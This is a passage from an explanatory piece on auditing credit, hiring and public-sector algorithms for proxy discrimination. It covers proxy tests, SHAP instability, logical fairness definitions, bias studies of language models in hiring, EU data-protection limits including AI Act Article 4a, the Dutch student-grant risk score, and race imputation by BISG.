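Sharma objects to this definition, even though it closely resembles the check on the employer's own website. Whether a feature counts as a proxy depends on what the model predicts, so the same column could be a proxy in a model of loan defaults but not in a model of income. The auditor also needs to know the outcomes, such as who repaid. Most importantly, the definition excludes a feature that has any predictive value of its own, however closely it is tied to the group. If husbands earn more than other men, "Husband" still predicts income among men, so it would not be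 a proxy for sex under the Federal Reserve's definition, even though it identifies men almost without error.

That objection is convincing if the auditor wants to know which features to protect outright. But the Federal Reserve's test is still useful for features that merely correlate with a protected one. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson observed in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) that US credit law and its enforcement have generally allowed lenders to use such features. An auditor can therefore use Sharma's test to find the features that need an explanation and the Federal Reserve's test to judge the explanation.

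### Many weak clues together

Tests of single features can't detect columns that reveal a protected feature, such as sex, only in combination. To detect these, the auditor can train a separate model to predict the protected feature from all the others. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model as the one under audit, since a simple model may miss combinations that a complex one would detect.

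In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model could predict attributes such as sex and race from the other columns in several well-known datasets. They scored each prediction by its AUC, which for sex is the chance that the model rates a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The AUC was only 0.69 for race in the COMPAS records, but 0.93 for sex in the Adult data. Deleting the sex column from the Adult data therefore does very little to prevent a model from inferring sex.

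A high AUC doesn't mean that a model will treat the groups differently. Ceccon and colleagues corrupted some of the training data to find out when strong proxies do harm. In the Adult data, they relabelled 20% of the high-earning women as low earners, trained a model and tested it on correct records. The gap between how often the model recognised high-earning men and high-earning women grew from 8 percentage points to 21. When they made the equivalent change to the COMPAS records, where the proxies are weaker, the gap between white and Black defendants rose from 17 points to 21, a change small enough to be due to chance.

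Datasets differ in many ways besides the strength of their proxies, so the researchers also removed the strongest proxies from the Adult data one at a time. The false labels then did less damage. An auditor who finds a high AUC should therefore ask how the organisation got its outcome labels. Strong proxies are a greater concern in a model trained on managers' past ratings than in one trained on reliable repayment records.

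### Changing an input and watching the output

A feature that could act as a proxy is a problem only if the model uses it. The most direct test is to change that feature in a real file, leave everything else alone and run the model again. If changing "Husband" to "Not in family" lowers an applicant's score from 72 to 64 and the cut-off is 70, the model uses the feature, and the change is enough to get the applicant refused a loan. For a numeric feature such as age, the auditor can run the model with every value from 18 to 80 and plot the scores.

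This test needs access to the model but not to its inner workings. It also gives a separate result for each applicant, whereas an average over all applicants might hide a feature's effect. For instance, if a feature raised half the scores by five points and lowered the other half by five, the average effect would be zero.

Changing one feature at a time can miss a proxy that has a substitute. Suppose a model adds ten points to the score if the relationship is "Husband" or the title is "Mr". Changing only one of these entries for a married man doesn't change his score, because the other still qualifies him for the points. His score drops by ten points only when both entries change. The auditor should also change features in groups, starting with those that the capacity tests flagged for the same protected feature.

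The altered file should also describe a person who could exist. For example, nobody is on maternity leave without a job, and few 19-year-olds have 15 years of work experience. A model's response to an impossible applicant may be meaningless, since nothing in its training data resembled that person.

Changing one feature, even realistically, tests only that feature's direct effect on the model's score. Weerts and colleagues describe a model for hiring programmers that gives a lot of weight to programming experience and almost none to degree subject, so changing the subject in an applicant's file has almost no effect. But someone who had actually studied computer science would probably have more programming experience, and so a higher score. To include this indirect effect, the auditor needs the causal graph as well as the model.

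### Attribution scores and the coin flip

Many auditors use feature-attribution scores, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features, to look for proxies. SHAP, the most widely used method, starts from the model's average prediction and measures how far each feature moves the prediction as the features become known one by one. The size of each move depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders.

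Suppose the average credit score is 50 and an applicant scores 70. Knowing the applicant's income moves the expected score from 50 to 60, and adding the postcode moves it to 70. In the other order, postcode moves it to 55 and income to 70. The credit for each feature is

income: (10 + 15) ÷ 2 = 12.5 points

postcode: (10 + 5) ÷ 2 = 7.5 points

The two numbers add up to the 20 points that separate this applicant from the average. An auditor can average the size of each feature's number over all applicants and rank the features. If a likely proxy such as postcode ranks near the top, the auditor can investigate it.

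Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that such a ranking can be arbitrary. Training usually involves some randomness, such as which records the software samples first. If postcode and income carry much the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on postcode, and the next may produce an about equally accurate model that relies mainly on income. In their computer-checked framework, an audit based on one model flags the proxy about half the time, so two auditors who each retrain the model could easily reach opposite conclusions.

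The result holds only when the proxy and the neutral feature are correlated and about equally important on average across training runs. In a simulation where two correlated features had equal effects on the outcome, their ranking changed in nearly half of the comparisons between models. When one feature had three times the effect of the other, the ranking never changed, however strong the correlation. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, so the conditions are common, but an auditor shouldn't assume that every ranking is due to chance.

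Their remedy is to train at least 25 models that differ only in their random starting point, and average the scores. Two features that remain too close to separate count as tied. The number of models needed depends on the gap between the two features' average scores (Δ) and how much that gap varies from one model to the next (σ):

number of models = 2.71 × σ² ÷ Δ²

If the variation is twice the gap, 11 models are enough. If it is four times the gap, the auditor needs 44.

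Caraker and colleagues go too far in calling SHAP-based proxy audits "provably unreliable", at least for audits of a model already in use. Their theorem is about what happens when someone retrains the model. They accept that SHAP correctly calculates its scores for any particular model, and applicants face a particular model. If that model relies on postcode, its reliance affects real people, even if another training run would have produced a model that relied on income.

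The theorem matters more for other claims. A lender can't take a clean result for this year's model as evidence about next year's. A dishonest lender could also train ten models and submit the one in which postcode ranks lowest. An auditor can guard against this by repeating the training with the lender's code and data, or at least by asking how many models the lender trained and how it chose among them.

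Relying less on rankings also helps. If income has an attribution score of 10 and postcode has a score of 9, a small change can reverse their order, but postcode matters either way. The auditor can use the scores to decide which features to examine, then change those features in real files and count how many decisions change.

### Rules that contain a hidden question

A model's use of a protected feature can be hard to see when the features are logically connected. Cooper and Bousdira illustrate this with an adoption agency that decides whether a couple may adopt a particular child. The agency considers three facts: whether the child is the same race as the first parent, whether the child is the same race as the second parent, and whether the parents are the same race as each other. They assume that the agency may try to match the child's race but may not penalise mixed-race couples, so only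 the third fact is protected.

The agency approves a couple if both parents share the child's race, or if neither does but the parents share a race with each other. This looks like a rule about matching the child. But if any two of the three facts are true, the third must be true as well, since all three people then have the same race. That leaves only five possible families:

| Child matches parent 1 | Child matches parent 2 | Parents match each other | Agency's rule | "Both match the child" | "At least one matches the child" |
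|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse | refuse | approve |
| no | yes | no | refuse | refuse | approve |
| no | no | yes | approve | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The agency's rule approves a couple exactly when the parents are the same race, even though it refers to the child.

An auditor who tested only the family in the top row could miss this. Changing "parents match" to "no" would produce an impossible family, so the auditor would have no valid comparison. The decision also seems to have an innocent explanation, because both parents match the child. Only comparing the two bottom rows, where neither parent matches the child, shows that the protected fact can change the result by itself.

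Cooper and Bousdira propose examining the explanations for each decision. An explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision for every possible person who has them. It must contain no unnecessary features, and no other explanation may cover all the same people and more. An explanation is fair if it contains no protected feature.

For the family in the top row, "both parents match the child" guarantees approval. "The parents match each other" also guarantees it and covers the fourth row too, so this broader explanation replaces the narrower one. The only remaining explanation is therefore unfair.

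A classifier can meet this standard in a weaker or a stronger form:

- **Existential fairness:** every decision has at least one fair explanation.
- **Universal fairness:** every explanation of every decision is fair.

The table's other two rules show the difference. If the agency requires both parents to match the child, it can explain each refusal by pointing to a parent who doesn't match. That is a fair explanation, so the rule is existentially fair. But no mixed-race couple can adopt, and "the parents are of different races" also explains every refusal of such a couple, so the rule is not universally fair. If the agency requires only one parent to match, the rule is universally fair, and mixed-race couples can adopt.

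These definitions can also show that a rule is unfair even if it passes fairness through unawareness. In another of Cooper and Bousdira's examples, a company lets employees work from home if they have recently taken parental leave, except part-time employees who took leave both before and after the birth. The rule never mentions sex, but at this company women who give birth must take both kinds of leave, and part-time men can't. The exception therefore applies only to women. No man has the same leave and working hours, so the auditor can't find two people who differ only in sex. The refusal still has just one explanation, "a woman who works part-time", and it is unfair.

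### What the logical tests cost

The extra protection requires more computation. To check fairness through unawareness, the auditor can use a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a set of logical conditions true together. The solver searches for two possible people who have the same unprotected features but get different decisions, and the model passes if no such pair exists. Running the solver once is enough, provided someone can write the model and the constraints as logical formulas. Researchers have done this for random forests and some other common types of model.

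Explanations are harder to check because the questions are nested. For existential fairness, the solver must show that, for every person, there is a set of features that guarantees the decision for every similar person, and that no broader unfair set replaces it. Each switch between "for every" and "there is" can make the problem much harder.

| Test | What it requires | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness through unawareness | No two possible people differ only in protected features and get different decisions | One request to a SAT solver |
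| Universal fairness | No decision has an unfair explanation | Up to three nested layers of "for every" and "there is" |
| Existential fairness | Every decision has a fair explanation | Up to four nested layers |

The figures for the two kinds of explanation-based fairness are upper limits, and nobody has shown that the tests always reach them. Still, Cooper and Bousdira concede that their definitions are hard to apply in practice.

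Many audits need only the least demanding test. Cooper and Bousdira prove that all three tests give the same answer if no constraint connects a protected feature to an unprotected one, so the auditor can start by listing the constraints. If the only constraint is that nobody can be on sick leave without a job, and neither sick leave nor employment is protected, the least demanding test is enough. If a constraint connects sex to parental leave, the auditor can examine by hand the few decisions it affects. An auditor who has extended protection to the descendants of a protected feature can run the same tests on the longer list of protected features.

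The constraints also need checking. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) analysed a model trained on German credit records. It rated an invented applicant called Yahya as a good risk, and the explanation listed his age, savings, length of loan, marital status and reason for borrowing, but not his sex. Yahya was single and wanted to buy a car, and the data contained no single woman who had borrowed for a car. Sonna and Grastien treat the explanation as proxy discrimination because it could apply only to men.

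Single women do buy cars, so this constraint only reflects a gap in an old dataset. A lender using the model today would receive applications from them, and the explanation would apply to them too. An auditor should accept a constraint only if a definition, a law or a firm policy supports it. If a combination is merely missing from the data, that is a reason to collect more data.

### When there is no column to mark

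All these tests depend on the model receiving its information in columns. A language model that reads a CV or a covering letter receives text, so an auditor has no column to protect or delete. The text may reveal an applicant's sex through a first name, a women's football team or a gap in employment. Sharma cites Anthis and colleagues (2025), who argue that general-purpose language models can't satisfy fairness through unawareness, partly because they can infer such facts from what they read.

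An auditor can change the text and check whether the output changes. Weerts and colleagues expect this to work for an obvious clue, such as the word "women's" on a CV, but not for subtle ones such as writing style, because it is hard to write a "male" version of a letter that differs in no other way. Features are also hard to separate in photographs. Software can highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction, but if it highlights a face, the auditor still doesn't know whether the model responded to skin colour or something else.

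Names are the easiest clue to change, and researchers have repeated the classic résumé experiment on language models. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, David Rozado (2025) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and asked them to choose the better candidate. Each pair of CVs appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so any difference in quality cancelled out. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman about 57% of the time.

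When the models rated one CV at a time, women's advantage almost disappeared. An auditor who tested only single ratings could therefore pass a system that an employer uses to compare candidates in pairs. Most models also tended to choose whichever candidate came first.

*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An and colleagues, 2025) used single ratings on a much larger scale. The researchers randomly assigned names to about 361,000 résumés and had several models score them. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, but Black men scored lower than comparable white men. At a typical cut-off, the differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points, which is small for one applicant but would affect many people across thousands of applications.

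The direction of the bias varies between systems. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested models that rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests. An auditor can't assume a result for one model holds for another, or for a newer version of the same one.

Realistic details can also change a test's result. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that simple instructions not to discriminate worked in a bare test but stopped working when the prompt included a company description and told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black and female candidates.

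Removing the names did not solve the problem, because the models also responded to clues such as which college a candidate had attended. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this. An auditor therefore can't rely on a model's explanation of its decision and has to compare the decisions themselves.

Dialect is harder to change than a name. According to Sharma's summary, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that language models gave worse outcomes to speakers of African American English because of their dialect alone. Kondapally and colleagues (2026) found that this bias grows when a model compares texts in different dialects side by side. This finding and Rozado's results suggest that auditors should look especially closely at systems that rank applicants against each other.

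A good test of a hiring system would use the employer's own instructions, job descriptions and cut-off. The auditor would put different names on the same real CVs, present each pair in both orders, and then repeat the test without names but with different colleges, clubs or dialects. The auditor should repeat each run several times, since a language model may answer the same question differently each time, and count a gap only if it is larger than that random variation.

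Sharma also suggests screening the text before the hiring model reads it. One program would estimate how strongly the text reveals the applicant's membership in a protected group, and another would rewrite revealing passages, for instance by changing dialect into standard English. Sharma hasn't tested this and warns that researchers have done little to check whether such rewriting preserves meaning. For a job that involves writing, the rewriting would also remove some of what the employer needs to judge.

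## Auditing when the protected feature was never recorded

To compare results across groups, an auditor has to know who belongs to each group. The auditor needs the same information to measure how well postcode reveals ethnicity. Many organisations never collected this information, often because the law discouraged or forbade it.

Missing records can hide discrimination from everyone involved. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a bank whose website automatically refuses a loan. The customer can't tell whether the bank refuses members of one group unusually often, and neither can the bank if it never asked about ethnicity.

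Most files record sex and date of birth, so an auditor can easily end up comparing only men with women and young people with old. The audit then omits ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, even where the law protects them.

The problem also exists in the United States. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, explain that lenders are generally barred from collecting applicants' race, except for mortgages, where the law requires it. An American bank may therefore be able to compare approval rates by race for its mortgages but not for its credit cards.

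### Two lists that don't match

In the EU, the main obstacle is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which bans the use of certain "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories overlap with the grounds in the EU's equality directives, but the two lists are not the same:

| Feature | Protected by the equality directives | Special category under the GDPR |
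|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | yes | yes |
| Religion or belief | yes | yes |
| Sexual orientation | yes | yes |
| Disability | yes | yes, as health data |
| Sex | yes | no |
| Age | yes | no |
| Trade-union membership | no | yes |
| Political opinions | no | yes |
| Genetic data | no | yes |
| Biometric data, such as fingerprints | no | yes |

The Dutch article *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025) points out that the GDPR's special data categories and the features protected by the equality directives each include something the other leaves out. A French bank can compare men and women using its own files if it follows the ordinary rules on personal data, but it needs one of the GDPR's exceptions to compare ethnic groups. The GDPR also restricts data on trade-union membership, though the equality directives give an auditor no reason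 to compare members with non-members. An auditor who used the GDPR's categories as the protected set would therefore include union membership and leave out sex.

The data rules were partly meant to prevent discrimination. The same article quotes a Council of Europe resolution from the 1970s, under which "information which might lead to unfair discrimination should not be recorded". This made sense when a clerk had to see someone's religion on a form to act on it. But when a model uses proxies, not recording the feature mainly makes discrimination harder to detect. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) describes the resulting dilemma, in which organisations should check their systems for bias on exactly the features they generally may not record.

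Consent is one of the GDPR's exceptions, but according to *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), recruiters generally can't rely on it to collect sensitive data for fairness checks. Consent must be freely given, and a job applicant may reasonably fear that refusing will count against them.

### What the AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, provides a narrower route. At first it let only the developers of high-risk systems, which include most hiring and credit-scoring tools, use special-category data to look for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that provision with Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and the developers and users of other AI systems and models.

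These organisations "may exceptionally process special categories of personal data" if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Commission had proposed requiring only that it be necessary, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that legislators restored the stricter wording. The organisation must still comply with the GDPR, and must also meet six conditions:

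- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
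- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data.

Article 4a has applied since 27 July 2026, so a bank can already use it. The duty to examine data for bias starts on 2 December 2027 for developers of high-risk hiring and credit systems, and on 2 August 2028 for developers of high-risk AI in regulated products. The regulation's preamble says they may use Article 4a before then to prepare.

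Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the change creates no obligation to test for bias. That is true of Article 4a, but developers of high-risk systems have that duty under another article of the Act.

The new wording may also close a gap. Before the change, *Co-designing for Compliance* argued that the Act's exception didn't cover monitoring a system's results after release. The Act now seems to permit a bank or employer that uses a high-risk system to do this monitoring. It is less clear whether the system's developer may do so, because the developer's permission still refers to checks on training and test data.

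The ban on sharing the data with other parties may cover outside auditors. It is probably safest for the bank's own staff to run the comparison and give the auditor only the totals, but the auditor should get legal advice first.

*Co-designing for Compliance* explores multi-party computation, which lets several organisations calculate a result together without seeing each other's data. In a simple version, an applicant's software splits a yes-or-no answer about ethnicity into two random-looking numbers and sends one to the employer and the other to an independent body. Neither number reveals the answer by itself, but the two organisations can combine their totals to count how many people in each group got an interview. It isn't clear whether this would break Article 4a's ban on sharing.

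### The Dutch student grants

Article 4a only permits organisations to use sensitive data, and an organisation that has none still has to find another way to check its decisions. The best-documented example comes from the Netherlands, where the government's education agency, DUO, paid a grant to students who lived away from their parents. Some students claimed it while still living at home, so from 2012 to 2023 DUO used a risk score to help decide whom to investigate. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, reproduce the formula:

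score = education factor × (points for age and distance from parents + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the most basic vocational courses and 0.8 for university. Younger students and those who lived closer to their parents got more points. The adjustment depended on a student's registration history and was zero for many students. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk.

A 21-year-old who lived 3 km from their parents received 65 points. If their adjustment was zero, they scored 1.2 × 65 = 78 on a basic vocational course, which was high risk, and 0.8 × 65 = 52 at university, which was not. A vocational student of the same age who lived 30 km away scored 24.

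The formula did not include ethnicity or migration background. But students with a non-European migration background (they or at least one parent were born outside Europe) were more likely to take vocational courses and live near their parents, so the formula gave them high scores more often. It scored more than 350,000 students. In 2024 the education minister apologised on the government's behalf for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

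DUO had no record of students' migration backgrounds. After people raised concerns about bias, it asked the national statistics office, Statistics Netherlands, for totals by country of birth and origin. The non-profit Algorithm Audit used these totals in a first audit, which found the disparity. Holstege and colleagues then asked whether an auditor could have found the same group without any data on migration.

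### Finding the worst-treated group without labels

Their method is a form of clustering, in which software sorts people into groups with similar features. Ordinary clustering ignores how the system treated people, but this version looks for groups that the system treated differently. It needs only each student's education, age and distance from their parents, and whether the rule rated them high risk:

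1. Put all the students in one cluster.
2. Choose the cluster in which the ratings vary most, and split it into two clusters of students with similar features.
3. Keep the split if both new clusters are large enough and at least one has a high-risk rate no lower than the original cluster's.
4. Repeat until no further split qualifies.

To guard against chance findings, Holstege and colleagues formed the clusters from 80% of the records, tested them on the other 20%, and corrected for testing several clusters.

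They first applied the method to the students of 2014. After they left out 34,050 students whose risk the rule could not rate, 214,599 remained. The software found three clusters:

| | University | Higher professional education | Vocational, near parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| Rated high risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Estimated non-European migration background | 10% | 17% | 41% |

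The column headings describe the typical student in each cluster, although only the university cluster consisted entirely of students in one type of education. Students in the vocational cluster were also unusually likely to be 15 to 18 or over 24.

The software produced the first two rows without any data on migration. For the last row, Holstege and colleagues used a table from Statistics Netherlands that gave the share of students with a non-European background for each of the 160 possible combinations of education, age and distance. Everyone with the same combination was in the same cluster, so a weighted average of these shares gave the share for each cluster.

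The pattern was similar in 2019, when fewer types of student could get the grant. The software found two clusters. In one, the rule rated 46% of students as high risk, and an estimated 36% had a non-European background. In the other, the figures were 17% and 14%.

### What the clusters leave open

The 50% and 3% are high-risk rates for clusters of students, not for students with and without a migration background. Most students in the worst-treated cluster had a Dutch or European background. If, within each cluster, the rule rated students with a non-European background high risk as often as everyone else, the 2014 figures would imply high-risk rates of about 28% for those students and 18% for everyone else. That is still a serious gap, but it is far smaller than the gap between clusters.

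The assumption behind that calculation could be wrong. In the vocational cluster, 50% of students were high risk and 41% had a non-European background. Based on these two numbers alone, either all or none of the students with a non-European background could have been high risk. The 160 combinations narrow this range, because the rule gave nearly the same score to everyone in a combination. An auditor with such a detailed table could estimate the gap between the two groups directly, without using clusters.

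Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that the totals don't allow a precise analysis of how ratings, clusters and migration background are related. They add that clustering can't establish unlawful discrimination, because experts have to judge the result in its legal context. They studied the ratings, not whether students had claimed grants improperly. DUO had checked only 3,179 of the students, so the audit can't show whether the rule wrongly flagged one group more often.

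The case is also a fairly easy test for the method. The rule gave more points to vocational students and to those near their parents, and the software, as expected, found a cluster of students with both traits. Connecting that cluster with migration was harder and required the official statistics. The researchers already knew what the first audit had found, and several of them work for Algorithm Audit, which offers the software. An auditor who started from the cluster alone might have reported a disadvantage for vocational students without considering ethnicity.

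Clustering also misses small groups. For the 2014 data, the researchers required each cluster to have at least 5,000 students, so a badly treated group of 1,000 would have disappeared into a larger cluster.

### Guessing race from a name and address

American auditors have often tried to fill in the missing column. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), estimates each person's race from their surname and where they live:

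P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all races)

P(race | surname) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the racial group. P(area | race) is the share of the group's members who live in the area.

Suppose there are only two groups, and 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white. The person lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 4 in every 10,000 Black people and 1 in every 10,000 white people. The chance that this person is Black is

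(0.3 × 0.0004) ÷ (0.3 × 0.0004 + 0.7 × 0.0001) = 63%

Based on the surname alone, the person was more likely to be white, but adding the address made it more likely that they were Black. A newer version of the method also uses first names. If this person's first name is three times as common among Black people as among white people, the chance that they are Black rises to 84%.

The calculation assumes that, within each racial group, name and address are unrelated. This isn't quite true, since relatives often share a surname and live near each other.

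The CFPB used the method in car loan cases, including a 2013 case in which Ally Bank had to pay borrowers $80 million. Republican staff in the House of Representatives attacked the method as "junk science". Insurance regulators have since taken an interest too, and Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers' models rely on such guesses.

### How wrong guesses distort the gap

In March 2026 Xin and colleagues tested what happens when an auditor uses guessed race in a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much an outcome differs between groups after adjusting for other factors. They took about 1.85 million voters in 100 zip codes from North Carolina's voter register, which includes self-reported race. They assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same zip code. Then they guessed each voter's race by choosing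 the most likely group based on first name, surname and zip code.

About 81% of the guesses were right, and 74% of the people labelled Black had described themselves as Black. But the method correctly labelled only 65% of the Black voters, and labelled 32% of them white.

The table shows how much more each group paid per month than white voters, in dollars:

| Group | Gap using self-reported race | Gap using guessed race | Error |
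|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.77 | −14% |
| Black | 2.66 | 3.42 | +29% |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 3.32 | −6% |
| Other | 2.53 | 2.93 | +16% |

Guessing race made some gaps look smaller and others larger. The error for Black voters persisted after Xin and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, and local income, poverty and unemployment. The adjusted gap was $1.74 with self-reported race and $2.27 with guessed race, about 31% too large. For the other groups, the adjusted gap was off by about 5% or less.

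Two effects change the measured gap in opposite directions. One is that wrong labels mix the groups together, which shrinks the gap. Suppose white drivers pay 100 on average and Black drivers 110. If 20% of the people labelled Black are really white, the average for that label is 108. If 10% of the people labelled white are really Black, the average for that label is 101. The auditor then sees a gap of 7 instead of 10. In the North Carolina data, mixing alone would have cut the gap for Black voters from $2.66 to $1.71.

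The other effect comes from where the mistakes happen. The method tends to label people according to the majority in their area, so it misses many Black voters in white areas and labels some white voters in Black areas as Black. Too many of the people it labels Black therefore come from mostly Black zip codes, where premiums were higher. For Black voters, this more than offset the mixing.

An auditor shouldn't use the 29% as a general correction, because the premiums in this study varied only by zip code, age and sex, and the guesses also relied on zip code, which probably made the location effect unusually strong. Earlier studies of real loans have found errors in both directions. Xin and colleagues conclude that guessed race can help diagnose a problem but can't measure discrimination definitively, which seems right. Errors in the guesses could easily create a gap of a few per cent in such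 an audit, or hide a real one.

Guessing the protected feature doesn't avoid the GDPR either. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data that indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation count as special category data. A column of ethnicities guessed from surnames would probably count too.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Asking people | The size of the gap, including for combinations such as Black women | How the system treated people who didn't answer |
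| Official totals | Whether the people a rule penalises come mostly from one group | The exact gap, unless the totals are as detailed as the rule |
| Guessing from names and addresses | Whether there may be a large gap | Its exact size, or the race of any particular person |
| Clustering | Which combinations of recorded features get the worst results | Whether the people affected share a protected feature |

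Asking people gives the best evidence, and the auditor doesn't need to ask everyone. With about 500 people in each group, an auditor could measure a gap between 28% and 18% to within about 5 points, if the people who answered were typical. Surveying a small sample also exposes sensitive data about fewer people than adding a column to every customer's file.

In the EU, the auditor should usually start with clustering and official totals, since Article 4a allows the use of sensitive data only when other data isn't enough. If these methods suggest a gap but can't show its size, the organisation has a good argument that asking a sample of people about the protected feature is strictly necessary. The argument still holds if no suspicious cluster is found, because neither method can rule out a gap.

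Article 4a may not cover every system, because the AI Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules people wrote, as DUO's did. An organisation with such a system may have to find another exception in the GDPR or ask its national statistics office for totals.

In the United States, starting with guessed race is often the only practical option. The auditor can ask a sample of people their race, after getting legal advice on whether the lending rules allow it, and use the answers to check how often and where the guesses are wrong. If that isn't possible, the auditor should report a range for the gap instead of a single figure.

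When none of these methods is available, the auditor should keep ethnicity in the protected set and mark it "not tested", so that nobody mistakes an audit of sex and age for an audit of every legally protected feature.
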